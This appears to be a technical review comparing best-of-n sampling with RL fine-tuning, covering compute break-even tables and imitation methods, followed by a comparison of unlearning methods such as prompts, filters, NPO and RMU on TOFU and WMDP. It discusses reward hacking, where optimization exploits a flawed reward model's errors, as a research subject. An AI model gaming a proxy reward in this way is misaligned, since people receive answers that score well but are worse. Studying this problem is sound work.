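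Best-of-n beat RL on a browsing task with human judges, while RL narrowly beat best-of-n on general instructions with an artificial judge. Neither experiment is a good guide to which method would do better with today's models and reward models, but later work has repeatedly found the same rise and fall in true quality.

### Why the gains run out

Some disappointment is unavoidable when a reward model is noisy. If its score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution, then choosing high scorers raises true quality by only this fraction of the apparent gain:

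Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the noise in the score varies as much as true quality does, half the apparent gain is real, and true quality would still rise with every increase in the score. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as the score rose, so their proxies must also have had another kind of error, such as badly overrating a few unusual answers.

Best-of-n sampling returns bad answers that score highly more often as n grows. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. Best-of-16 returns such an answer in 0.016 percent of cases, and best-of-1,000 in 1 percent.

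Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to prevent this in RL had the same effect as stopping the training early, and gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods like direct preference optimization, which don't use a separate reward model. The RL curve above fit how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline.

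More preference data does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much any method can gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Leaving aside how many of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt, the gain can't exceed roughly

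σ·√(2·min(K, log M))

Once K exceeds log M, the data can't support further optimisation, and moving the model further from its starting point mostly fits it to the reward model's errors.

In a test, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. They trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, though log M alone explained 99.0 percent. If the gain were proportional to the square root of log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 percent.

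Aouad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with the exp(reward/β) weights of RL's ideal solution. This suggests the supply of preference data limits both methods in much the same way. But they applied those weights to answers the original model had already produced, and trained nothing by RL. Their experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing from the same pool of answers and can't show whether RL training would find answers outside it.

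### Whether best-of-n is the best way to choose

In 2025, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, challenged the idea that best-of-n is optimal. They measured the expected true reward instead of the win rate, and asked how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison model. Without constants and logarithms, their upper limit on the shortfall is

C/n + ε·√n

C measures how much more often the comparison model gives its answers than the original model does. ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's answers. Drawing more answers reduces the first term, because they are more likely to include a good one. It increases the second, because best-of-n is more likely to pick an answer that the reward model has overrated.

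The two terms are equal when n = (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can't guarantee a smaller shortfall than this, while the best possible method has one proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001 before constants, so best-of-n's could be ten times as large as necessary.

They propose a method that replaces exp(r/β) with max(0, (r − λ)/β), where λ is chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. This multiplier grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so an overrated answer gains less. In tests on school mathematics with one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. The new method needs somewhat more samples than best-of-n, and the right β depends on quantities the operator usually doesn't know.

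None of this favors RL. Huang and colleagues point out that the ideal solution of KL-penalised RL can also fail to achieve the smallest possible shortfall, whatever the value of β.

One of them, Block, later argued that the criticism of best-of-n depended on how error and performance were measured. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so the size of a reward has no clear meaning. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) therefore measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks a pair of answers wrongly, and judge each method by its win rate under the true reward. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They add that in the 2025 experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complex method or matched it with fewer samples.

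The two results are compatible because one uses win rate and the other uses average true reward, which is far more sensitive to rare disasters. If best-of-n returns a catastrophic answer once in 1,000 queries, its win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if that answer is 10,000 times as harmful as a typical good answer is helpful, the average true reward falls below zero. Win rate is a sensible measure for ordinary chat, where answers differ in style and usefulness. For safety, where a few answers can do most of the harm, the 2025 result's average true reward seems more relevant, and best-of-n does less well on it.

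By either measure, best-of-n leads to reward hacking when n is too large. To counter this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers, keeping the top-scoring 1/M of them and returning one of those at random. With n = 64 and M = 16, the answer comes from the top four. With M fixed, drawing more answers makes the cut-off more accurate without favoring the very highest scores more strongly. The method is almost as simple as best-of-n, but someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n can be tuned.

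Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, studied another softened version, which returns answer i with probability

exp(rᵢ/τ)/Σ exp(rⱼ/τ)

A very small τ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random pick. If three answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and τ is 0.1, the method returns them 73, 27 and 0.02 percent of the time, whereas best-of-n would always return the first. Aminian and colleagues found that sampling this way reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

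As n grows, this version approaches the optimal solution of KL-penalised RL with β = τ. An operator can therefore get close to the goal of RL fine-tuning without training the language model, as long as the original model produces the favored answers often enough for them to appear among the n samples.

### What RL adds beyond resampling

Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. This is a safeguard against a bad reward model. If the original model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million queries, best-of-16 gives it at most 16 times in a million. It also limits how much best-of-n can help. If the model gives a good answer with probability p, best-of-n can return one with probability at most

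1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent sample has probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of 16 is good is 97 percent when p is 20 percent, but only 1.6 percent when p is 0.1 percent. A model that already declines a dangerous request one time in five therefore needs only a reliable way to select the refusal, but sampling 16 answers will rarely help a model that almost never finds a correct proof.

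RL can in principle go further than best-of-n sampling because each round samples from the model that the last round improved. If ten rounds each doubled the probability of a rare good answer, the answer would become about 1,000 times as common. Researchers disagree about how often RL makes rare answers common in practice, and how often it only concentrates probability on answers the model already gave fairly often.

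Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL training on problems that a program can check. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

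An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the original model solves problem A on 30 percent of attempts and problem B on 2 percent. RL raises the success rate on A to 90 percent and lowers it on B to zero, so average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

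Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model on 23 of 25. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where a correct answer must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

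This supports best-of-n less than it may appear to. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, while best-of-n must also select a correct one, so the two are equal only with a perfect checker. Without one, a user who receives a single answer is much better off with a model that is right 45 percent of the time than with one right 16 percent of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why RL can get stuck. In a popular algorithm called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt's influence on the weights depends on

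(its reward − the group's average reward)/(the group's standard deviation)

The algorithm adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards and their average are all zero, so the problem has no effect on the weights. When each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a group of eight contains a success less than 1 percent of the time.

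Cai and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems that it could barely solve, or couldn't solve, in 256 attempts. They then ran ordinary RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary RL alone, it fell by 0.5 points, a change small enough to be noise.

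Much of the improvement may come from the stronger model's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that RL can find new abilities alone. It does show that a few examples can let RL learn from very hard problems from which it would otherwise learn nothing. Resampling can't use such examples unless someone also trains the model on them or puts them in the prompt.

Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic research, including evidence that longer and more carefully controlled RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. The negative results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about leading companies' much larger models and longer training runs.

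RL's advantage should be greatest on long tasks, because improvements at each step multiply. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the original model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so even best-of-64 with a perfect checker would succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time. If RL raised the success rate at each step to 98 percent, the model would complete the task in 36 percent of single attempts.

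The same arithmetic makes the training difficult. If the only reward comes at the end, every attempt fails in almost every group, and GRPO gets no training signal. Developers can start with shorter tasks or reward partial progress. Yue and colleagues suggest training models over many rounds of interaction with an environment, but they tested only single answers to mathematics, programming and visual problems. An operator can also apply best-of-n to each step instead of the whole task. With a perfect check at every step, best-of-4 would raise the success rate per step from 80 to 99.8 percent, enough to complete the task 92 percent of the time. For long tasks, the choice depends heavily on whether anyone can judge each step before the task ends.

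## When sampling n times costs more than training once

Best-of-n and RL fine-tuning can use the same reward model, so the cost of training it cancels out when an operator compares them. What remains is the one-off cost of the RL run, F, against the cost of generating n − 1 extra answers and scoring all n on every query. If generating an answer costs g and scoring one costs s, the break-even number of queries is

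Q* = F/[(n − 1)g + ns]

Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, its reward model is the same size, and answers are 500 tokens long. At two operations per parameter per token, generating or scoring one answer takes about 8×10¹² operations. With n = 16, best-of-n adds 15 generations and 16 scorings, or about 2.5×10¹⁴ operations per query. An RL run of 10²¹ operations therefore uses less compute than best-of-n after about 4 million queries. A service with a million queries a day reaches that number in four days, and one with 1,000 a day takes 11 years.

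### What moves the break-even point

The cost of an RL run depends mainly on how many answers it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute for generating those answers, running the original model on them (for the KL penalty) and updating the weights. An update takes about three times as much compute as generating the same text, according to the formulas in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026). With scoring included, each training answer in the example costs as much as generating six answers. A run on M answers therefore breaks even after

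6M/(2n − 1)

queries. With n = 16, that is roughly one query for every five training answers. The run of 10²¹ operations would cover about 21 million answers, and the table keeps that number fixed while n or the scorer changes.

| n | Scorer's parameters | Operations for the RL run | Extra operations per query | Break-even queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion | 1.0×10²¹ | 5.6×10¹³ | 18 million |
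| 16 | 8 billion | 1.0×10²¹ | 2.5×10¹⁴ | 4.0 million |
| 64 | 8 billion | 1.0×10²¹ | 1.0×10¹⁵ | 1.0 million |
| 16 | 0.8 billion | 0.85×10²¹ | 1.3×10¹⁴ | 6.4 million |
| 16 | 70 billion | 2.3×10²¹ | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 1.8 million |

A larger scorer makes both methods more expensive, but it hurts best-of-n more because the operator has to run it on every query.

Many RL runs are much smaller than the one in the example. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics took 6.7×10¹⁹ operations with one method that combines RL with expert solutions and 8.8×10¹⁹ with another. At the example's compute per query, these training runs would break even after about 270,000 and 350,000 queries.

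Each new model needs its own RL run, so the 4 million queries needed to justify that run must come within the model's working life. Over the median life of sixteen months, that is about 8,300 queries a day. The period can be shorter if the operator's preferences change. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that best-of-n then needs only an updated reward model, whereas a trained model needs retraining. An operator that revises its rules every three months would need about 44,000 queries a day to justify a full RL run each time.

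All of these figures assume that the RL model's single answer is as good as the best of n, and the n needed for that varies by task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared checkpoints from an RL run that trained a model to write code that draws pictures. It estimates that an early checkpoint would catch up with later ones only when each gets between a million and 100 million samples, compared with hundreds or thousands in mathematics. The paper concludes that best-of-n would need about a million candidates to match RL. But the estimate extends fitted lines to the point where both models tie with the same number of samples. Matching a single answer from the RL model, which is what the formula requires, should take far fewer.

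### What counting operations leaves out

Best-of-n can take less chip time than its operation count suggests, because a chip that is writing one answer has capacity to spare for others. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, fitted 120 answers at a time on one 80-gigabyte chip. On a busy server, though, other users' queries already fill that capacity, so sampling n answers per query cuts the number of queries the server can handle by about a factor of n.

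Users may also notice a delay that the operation count doesn't show. An ordinary chatbot displays its answer as it writes, but best-of-n can't display anything until it has generated and scored all the candidates. Other sampling methods can be slower still. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that power sampling, which relies on a compute-heavy, step-by-step random search, took considerably longer than ordinary sampling.

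RL also uses compute that is easy to overlook, including the runs that a developer discards. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran standard RL at four strengths of KL penalty to compare it with their own method. Four full runs would raise the break-even point in the example from 4 million to 16 million queries. Tuning n takes much less compute, because a developer can generate 64 answers per prompt once and use subsets of them to test every smaller n.

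Staff time can matter more than compute. Suppose a chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour. The RL run then costs about $1,700, and each query that avoids best-of-16 saves $0.00043. If RL takes one engineer a month longer to set up, at $100 an hour, that adds $16,000 and raises the break-even point to about 41 million queries. A team new to RL may need longer. In 2024, Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* reported that prominent people in the field considered the open-source tools for large-scale RL on human preferences largely broken.

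### Training a model to imitate its own best answers

A developer who likes the answers from best-of-n can train the model to produce similar ones on the first attempt. The obvious way is to generate n answers to each of many prompts and fine-tune the model on the best answer to each. Gui and colleagues tried this with n = 8 on Pythia-2.8B and found only a marginal improvement. This method makes no use of the other seven answers to each prompt.

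Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst answer in each group. As the previous section showed, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1). It therefore raises the log of the ratio between the best answer's probability and the worst's by

(n − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst)

Averaged over random groups of n answers, this comes to

t = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

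which is 18.15 for n = 8. If y_b is the best answer, y_w the worst, π₀ the original model and π the model in training, BoNBoN minimises the average of

−α·log π(y_b) + (1 − α)·[log(π(y_b)/π(y_w)) − log(π₀(y_b)/π₀(y_w)) − t]²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner. The second pushes the gap between the two answers towards the size that best-of-n would give it. Used alone, the second term lets training lower the probability of both answers, as long as the worse one's falls further. In practice this shifted probability towards very long answers, and the first term prevents it. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

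In the dialogue tests, one BoNBoN model won about 85 percent of comparisons with the original model, compared with a theoretical 89 percent for best-of-8. DPO could reach a similar win rate, but its answers became almost twice as long. Training took about three hours on six chips, after the team had generated eight answers to each of about 107,000 dialogue prompts. Best-of-8 would generate as many answers in serving 107,000 queries, so on a popular service the training would soon save more computation than it used. However, the same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the results, so the test could not show whether the BoNBoN model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

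In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) used PPO to minimise the KL divergence from the trained model to the best-of-n distribution. If we ignore ties, this is the KL-penalised RL of the previous section, with log u as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as the weight on the KL penalty. They estimated u in advance by scoring a batch of ordinary answers to each prompt. Raising n doesn't require more of these answers. Even 32 per prompt, which took ten minutes in their test with a small model, gave competitive results.

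On film reviews, with a reward for positive sentiment, variational best-of-n supplied 50 percent of the fine-tuned models on the Pareto frontier for win rate and KL divergence. DPO supplied 42 percent, and PPO with the ordinary reward and BoNBoN supplied 4 percent each. On a summarisation task with n = 100, variational best-of-n beat ordinary PPO at low sampling temperatures, which make the model's choices less random, and roughly tied with it at high ones. Real best-of-n did better than every fine-tuned model on both tasks, so imitating it lost some quality.

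BOND avoids choosing a large n in advance. Best-of-2 applied to a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten rounds of perfect imitation would match best-of-1,024. The practical version updates its reference model gradually instead of in separate rounds, and needs only three answers per prompt at each step. Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with BOND and with standard RL. BOND scored 54.2 percent on school mathematics and 31.2 percent on GPQA, compared with 45.4 and 26.6 percent for standard RL. When another model compared the answers with those of three rival models, BOND's average scores were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than standard RL's, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each method. They don't show how much of best-of-n's quality BOND kept, because there is no matching result for Gemma with real best-of-n.

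Each of these three papers found its own method best. BoNBoN did well in its designers' tests and poorly in those of Amini and colleagues, while Sessa and colleagues found that BOND beat a simplified version of variational best-of-n. The three are therefore hard to rank, but the papers agree more closely on a more useful point, that a model can learn much of what best-of-n does while sampling only once per answer.

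### Stopping weak answers early

Best-of-n also takes less compute if the software abandons poor answers before they are finished. Sun, Haider and colleagues found that a reward model's score for the beginning of an answer correlated with its score for the whole answer. In one example, a user asked how to steal money from someone's bank account. A reply that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 at the end, while one that began to explain hackers' methods scored −1.88 and −0.50.

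Speculative rejection starts writing as many answers as a chip can handle. Whenever memory is about to run out, it scores the unfinished answers, drops the lowest-scoring ones, a fixed share each time, and continues with the rest. In the best reported case, one chip reached a reward that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 chips to match. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, speculative rejection's answers beat those of best-of-120 in 66 percent of comparisons on average, while best-of-3,840's answers beat them in 63 percent.

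The savings are smaller for a typical chatbot. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had alignment training, gave shorter answers, so there were fewer chances to reject any, and its win rate was only 55.5 percent. With n = 16, memory rarely runs out. If the software in the earlier example instead scored all 16 answers after 125 tokens and dropped half, the extra compute would fall by about a third and the break-even point would rise from 4 million to 6 million queries. Scoring early also creates a safety risk, because an answer can begin with a warning and then give dangerous instructions. The final scoring can still reject that answer, but the software may already have dropped better ones.

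### Simpler ways to train

The RL run can be cheaper too. Besides the language model, PPO trains a critic, a network of similar size that predicts the reward an unfinished answer will get. An older algorithm, REINFORCE, does without one. It waits for the complete answer and changes the answer's probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

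advantageᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ rⱼ, summed over j ≠ i

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that leaving out the critic saves memory. GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section, also leaves out the critic. Lambert describes GRPO's way of comparing answers as closely related to RLOO's.

RAFT is even simpler. It draws several answers, fine-tunes the model on the best, then repeats the process with the updated model. Gui and colleagues also fine-tuned on the best answers, with little improvement, but they drew all their answers from the original model.

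*Back to Basics* (2024) compared these algorithms on summaries and dialogue, using models with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of each trained model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
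| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

PPO's 32.0 percent probably understates how well it can perform. Its dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO with four answers, which suggests that something went wrong in training. The summary results are a fairer test, and REINFORCE led PPO by only 3 points there.

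RLOO and RAFT can be compared at nearly equal compute. RAFT updates the weights on only one of its four answers, so by the formulas above, each prompt takes about as much compute as generating 15 answers. RLOO with two answers takes about as much as generating 12. RLOO won 61.3 percent of comparisons on average and RAFT 59.5 percent, so RLOO did slightly better with slightly less compute. RAFT's performance also fell more when the researchers added noise to the rewards, since noise can make it pick the wrong answer to learn from. This is a serious weakness when the reward comes from an imperfect model of human preferences.

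Mathematics has cleaner rewards because a program can check the result. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tuned every algorithm's settings and averaged accuracy over three mathematics tests. RAFT++ is RAFT plus two of PPO's corrections for learning from answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
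|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT nearly matched PPO on the larger model, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. RAFT-style training improved faster than GRPO at first but fell behind later, because learning only from correct answers quickly made the model's answers less varied. A developer who can afford only a short run therefore loses little by using RAFT-style training.

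Simplifying the training method too far can leave very small models worse than they were before training. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school mathematics problems. They started from GRPO and removed PPO's limits on the size of each update, but kept the comparison within each group of answers. This version averaged 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than GRPO on five English tests, a difference that could easily be noise. When they also removed the group comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.9 percent, below the 32.8 percent it had scored before training. RAFT lowered the smallest model's score from 19.8 to 8.7 percent.

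The critic is thus the easiest part of PPO to give up, while comparing several answers to the same prompt seems well worth the extra compute. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) lists five REINFORCE-style algorithms that researchers in industry and universities have adopted to avoid the critic. A larger reward model does not always help. Interconnects describes an experiment in which PPO scored 1.2 points above DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model, but moving to a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised only some scores.

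### Choosing between sampling and training

For a short trial, best-of-n is usually the better choice. In the example, a pilot with 50,000 queries would use about 1.2×10¹⁹ extra operations, around 1 percent of the RL run, and the developer can change n or the reward model in an afternoon. Before training against the reward model, the developer can also use the trial to check whether it picks answers that people prefer.

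A company that can reach a model only through an online interface may have to use best-of-n, which needs only the text of the answers and a separate scorer, whereas RL and all three imitation methods change the model's weights. The company pays for n answers per query, so it may want to reserve best-of-n for the queries where a bad answer would do the most harm. If it uses best-of-n on 1 percent of queries, the break-even point in the example rises from 4 million to 400 million total queries.

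For a mass-market product, training is far cheaper. At 100 million queries a day, best-of-16 would cost as much as the whole RL run in about an hour. Even if training took four runs and a month of an engineer's time, it would pay for itself within a day. Large developers also tend to run RL on their models already, so adding another reward to an existing run may cost them much less than starting a new run. They can still combine the two methods by sampling a few answers from the trained model when a query is important enough.

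## Prompts, filters and plain fine-tuning against unlearning methods

Unlike best-of-n sampling and RL fine-tuning, unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as facts about a private person, the text of a novel or techniques for making a biological weapon. The cheapest approach is to tell the model not to talk about the subject. That can be enough if the developer only wants the model to withhold the knowledge, but not if the developer wants the knowledge gone.

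### Hiding knowledge and removing it

A company that runs a model on its own servers can hide knowledge with an instruction or a filter, because users see only what the company sends back. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without either one, so a developer who publishes weights has to remove the knowledge from them.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, describe weaknesses in both refusal and deletion. A model that refuses to use some knowledge still has it in its weights, and an attack may extract it. Most methods that try to delete knowledge lower the probability of particular answers in a training set, but a model can express the same fact in many other ways.

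The reference standard for removal is the model that the same training would have produced without the data to be forgotten. That model may still have learned the same facts from other documents. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) therefore distinguish removing the influence of certain data, which they call untraining, from removing a whole concept or ability.

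Retraining is rarely affordable. At the chip price assumed earlier, each of Tice and colleagues' training runs for a 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $50,000, and leading models cost far more to train. Even at $50,000 a run, retraining for each of 100 deletion requests a year would cost a developer $5 million. Retraining once a quarter would cost $200,000 a year, but some people would wait three months for their deletions.

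Several benchmarks avoid this expense by fine-tuning a model on new facts and then testing whether a method can make it forget some of them. In the TOFU benchmark, the facts are 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers can produce the reference model by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the facts that should be kept. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats this reference model as the gold standard. Nobody has an affordable reference model for facts that a model learned in pre-training.

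### What each method does

Prompts and filters leave the model's weights unchanged. A prompt instructs the model to act as if it didn't know the subject, while a filter blocks questions or answers about it.

The simplest form of fine-tuning trains the model further on data it should remember, in the hope that it will forget the rest. However, this training doesn't penalize the model for using the unwanted knowledge. Another option is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about what it should forget.

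Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. If p(y|x) is the model's probability for the answer y to the question x, gradient ascent minimises the average over the forget set F of

log p(y|x)

This loss has no lower limit. Training keeps pushing after the model has stopped giving the answer, which damages weights that other skills use. Gradient difference tries to prevent this by adding ordinary training on a retain set R:

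average over F of log p(y|x) − λ · (average over R of log p(y|x))

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade instead. With p₀ as the original model's probability and β as a setting, its loss on the forget set is the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p(y|x)/p₀(y|x))^β)

Writing r for p/p₀, each NPO update equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by

2r^β/(1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r and the multiplier are both 1. If β is 0.1 and every token of a 20-token answer has become ten times less likely, r is 10^(−20) and the multiplier is about 0.02, so training has almost stopped lowering that answer's probability. Developers usually add the same retain term as in gradient difference. A simplified version, SimNPO, drops p₀ and uses the average log probability per token, so it doesn't need the original model during training.

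Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations. If h is the altered model's activations at one layer and h₀ is the original model's, it minimises

‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

The first term pushes activations on the unwanted text x_F towards a random direction u, scaled by c. The second keeps activations on other text x_R as they were. Training changes only a few layers, and the later layers then receive scrambled input when the unwanted subject comes up.

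### A prompt and a filter on the standard benchmarks

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) asked in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* whether fine-tuning was necessary to do well on unlearning benchmarks. They assumed that people could reach the model only through an online interface and would ask plain questions without trying to break the safeguards.

In the Harry Potter benchmark, GPT-4 rates a model's familiarity with the books from 0 to 5 based on 300 answers. A two-sentence instruction to behave as if it had never known the series halved Llama-2-7B's score. Twenty steps of the benchmark's fine-tuning method lowered it further. With the instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 scored lowest. However, comparisons between different models don't isolate the effect of the method.

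As a side effect, the instruction cut the 7B model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday reasoning, from 57.7 to 18.9 percent, which is worse than guessing. A longer run of fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.7 percent. The instruction presumably disrupted the model's answers without removing its common sense, but an operator couldn't rely on it either way.

On TOFU, the instruction had no effect. A filter that searched for the forgotten authors' names blocked 92 to 100 percent of the questions about them and let the model answer all the other questions correctly. It worked so well because almost every TOFU question names exactly one author. An unmodified Llama-2-7B was a poor filter. When the forget set was 5 percent of the authors, it let through only a tenth of the correct answers about the remaining authors.

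The most demanding test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry used as a proxy for dangerous expertise. The prompt was "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The filter used Llama-2-7B to judge whether each question was suitable for a general college exam. If it wasn't, the filter instructed the main model to give a wrong answer. SSD and RMU are unlearning methods that change the model's weights, and their figures come from the original WMDP paper. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing gives 25%.

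| Method | Dangerous biology | Dangerous cybersecurity | Dangerous chemistry | General virology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |

Thaker and colleagues describe their results as comparable to fine-tuning, which is true for SSD but not for RMU on biology. The filter roughly matched SSD at forgetting and kept almost 16 more points of general knowledge. On biology, RMU removed 84 percent of the original model's advantage over guessing, while the filter removed 42 percent. But RMU also reduced the general virology score almost to the level of guessing, while the filter lowered it by only about 4 points. RMU's chemistry score did not change, probably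 because its training text didn't cover the subject.

The filter was quick to build but takes compute on every question. Training a 7-billion-parameter model by gradient difference on a million tokens from each of the two sets takes about 8×10¹⁶ operations. A filter of the same size that reads each 100-token question twice uses that many operations after about 30,000 questions. Searching for names takes almost no compute, but few subjects have a short list of names that identifies them.

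Thaker and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but doesn't output it, because they score only the output. Anyone who thinks fine-tuning is better because it changes the weights needs a test on which that makes a difference.

### Plain and specialised losses with equal tuning

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gives a better-controlled comparison of methods that do change the weights. It compares eight methods on the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the same task, forgetting 10 percent of TOFU, with 27 tuning tries for each.

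Their forgetting score combines four measures of how well the model can still produce the answers. The privacy score uses membership inference, which estimates from a model's confidence whether the model was trained on a given text. A model scores 1 if its results on these tests match the retrained model's. The score for retained ability measures how well the model answers other questions and whether it still writes fluently about the forgotten authors. The overall scores are harmonic means, as in AXBENCH.

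Dorna and colleagues don't give the compute for each method, so the last column is an estimate from the loss functions. It assumes equal amounts of forgotten and retained text and sets gradient difference to 1.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Retained ability | Overall | Overall without privacy | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | – |
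| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.3–0.6 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
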